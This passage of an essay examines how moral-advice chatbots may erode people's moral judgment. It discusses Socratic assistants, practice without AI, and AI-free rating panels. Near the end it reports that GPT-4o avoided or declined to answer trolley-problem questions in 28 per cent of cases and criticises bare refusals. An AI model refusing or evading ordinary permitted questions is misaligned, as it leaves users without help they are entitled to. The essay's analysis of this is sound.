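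Deference still seems reasonable in some cases. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, suggest that it may be acceptable when little is at stake, or when people know they can't resolve a question and reasonably expect someone else to do better. They add that this may not extend to AI, because we can hold a human adviser responsible for bad advice. I think a person in a crisis is better off adopting a sound verdict than reaching a mistaken one of their own. But correcting AI values becomes harder when people usually adopt a chatbot's verdicts, because they then have little except its earlier answers to judge its next one by.

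### Assistants that build judgment

AI could also help people reach their own verdicts. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a "Socratic" assistant, which examines its user's moral beliefs in conversation and tests whether they fit the facts, are consistent and stand up to ethical criticism. If Ana consulted it about the aunt, it might ask her what each relative would have to give up, and whether she would accept the plan if she lived nearest.

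Landes, Voinea and Uszkai prefer this design to a machine that makes moral decisions for people, and to one that learns its user's values and recommends whatever fits them. That second machine gives the user little reason to question those values. The three authors also distinguish authority from inspiration. A friend who tells you that it is raining is acting as an authority, but if the friend points at the window, you can see the rain for yourself and your belief no longer depends on trusting the friend.

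Asking people questions doesn't guarantee that they will think for themselves. "Are you sure you want the steak?" implies that the diner should order something else. A statement can make people think if they treat it as something to argue with. The design therefore depends on how users respond, and thinking a problem through is tiring, while getting a verdict is an immediate relief. Users also have to take the assistant seriously enough to answer.

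O'Neill and colleagues distinguish preparatory help from on-the-spot help, which helps to show which kinds would preserve judgment. Preparatory help comes before someone faces a particular question. An assistant might give people practice cases, train them to infer how others feel, or point out that their principles conflict. On-the-spot help comes while someone is deciding. In one example, a woman who is trying to eat less meat visits her grandmother, who has lovingly cooked a chicken. The assistant reminds the woman to think about how her grandmother will feel if she refuses it.

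That reminder may prevent a mistake, but it also means she doesn't have to think of the cook herself. If she gets one every time, she may never learn to. Training in advance still requires her to notice such things on her own, so it seems more likely to protect the ability people need to catch errors. However, it is less useful to someone who has to decide this evening. An assistant could do both by giving fewer reminders as its user improves.

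Any of these assistants could pass its blind spots on to its users. O'Neill and colleagues warn that designers' choices will influence what an assistant offers, in ways its users can't reconstruct. A Socratic assistant that never asks about consent may leave Ana feeling that she has thought of everything, which is arguably worse than accepting a verdict she knows she didn't examine.

The case for these designs is mainly philosophical. The closest experimental support comes from outside ethics. For example, the guided mathematics tutor largely avoided the harm done by an ordinary chatbot. That result makes it plausible that an assistant that leaves the thinking to its user would damage moral judgment less than an ordinary chatbot does. To show that it improves moral judgment, researchers would have to test users on new moral cases after taking the assistant away.

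### Practical protections

People could protect their judgment by writing down their own verdict and reasons before they ask for advice. They would get practice regardless of what the chatbot then said, and could more easily spot anything it left out by comparing its answer with their own reasons. This takes some time, and effort that people asking for advice are often trying to avoid. It does less to protect the verdict itself, since many people in Wolff's fourth study and many of the military cadets changed their first answers after advice. Those experiments did not measure whether deciding first helped preserve people's judgment.

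A developer could also benefit from these first verdicts. If users agreed to share them, the developer would have moral judgments that its chatbot had not influenced in the case at hand, though they would still reflect anything users had already learned from the chatbot.

Regular practice without AI is the most direct remedy for deskilling, if deskilling is happening. People might handle some moral questions on their own, or professionals might meet every month to discuss a difficult case. When the case is real, someone else can end up worse off if the chatbot's advice would have been better. Past or fictional cases avoid this risk. Practice also needs feedback, so a discussion with people who disagree is probably more useful than thinking alone for the same amount of time. This is still a proposal, and no one knows how much practice would be enough.

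Developers could protect their own supply of human judgments with rating panels that work without AI. Panel members would have no access to a chatbot while they worked, and would judge each case before seeing the chatbot's answer. In their studies, Cheung and colleagues could tell that the models' omission bias was stronger than people's only because some 1,250 people had answered the questions too. If those people had asked a chatbot first, the difference might have disappeared.

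Good panels cost more. Meincke and colleagues paid 17 experts $250 each and got 110 usable judgments, or roughly $39 per judgment. Their online participants received $15 each, or about $3 per judgment. Developers would also have to enforce the ban on AI use, since many online workers have used language models when unsupervised. A small panel also has blind spots, and banning AI during work doesn't undo a shift in members' verdicts from using it at home. It would help to recruit some members who rarely use chatbots and to choose people from different communities.

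Repeated testing with planted errors would show a developer when reviewers' judgment was getting worse, though it wouldn't preserve that judgment. To have a good chance of noticing a fall from 60 to 50 per cent in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, the developer would need about 390 errors in each round, or around 20 for each member of a panel of 20. That number is practical if the developer can write them, but someone has to know which answers are flawed. If the test writers have the same blind spot as the reviewers, the scores will stay high.

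A reviewer who fails the test may only need a reason to check, such as the bonus and feedback in the puzzle experiments, so it makes sense to try that before paying for training. Using planted errors to track moral judgment over several years is still a proposal.

Chatbots could ask users to judge some questions of value themselves. When Ana asks whether the plan is fair, the chatbot could set out what each person gains and loses and ask what she thinks. That would give her practice many times a year without her having to remember to do it. But the above-average ratings for conversations in which Claude acted as a moral arbiter suggest that some people would dislike this. A company that trained on those ratings could easily train the behaviour away, and users who wanted verdicts could move to a rival.

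Asking the user a question in return is also different from refusing to answer. In the trials with the trolley problem, GPT-4o avoided a clear answer or declined to give one in 28 per cent of cases. A bare refusal doesn't help people think the problem through, and a reply about how complicated ethics is may not be much better. A chatbot also shouldn't hold back a serious objection just to give the user practice in moral judgment. If it can see that the sister has had no say, telling Ana so does more good than hoping she will notice.

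A flaw that the chatbot can't detect is harder to address. The chatbot could still end its answer with a question that doesn't depend on finding the flaw, such as who else the plan affects and whether anyone has asked them. Ana might skip the question because it comes at the end. But it adds only one line, and answering it would lead her to the person who knows what is wrong with the plan.
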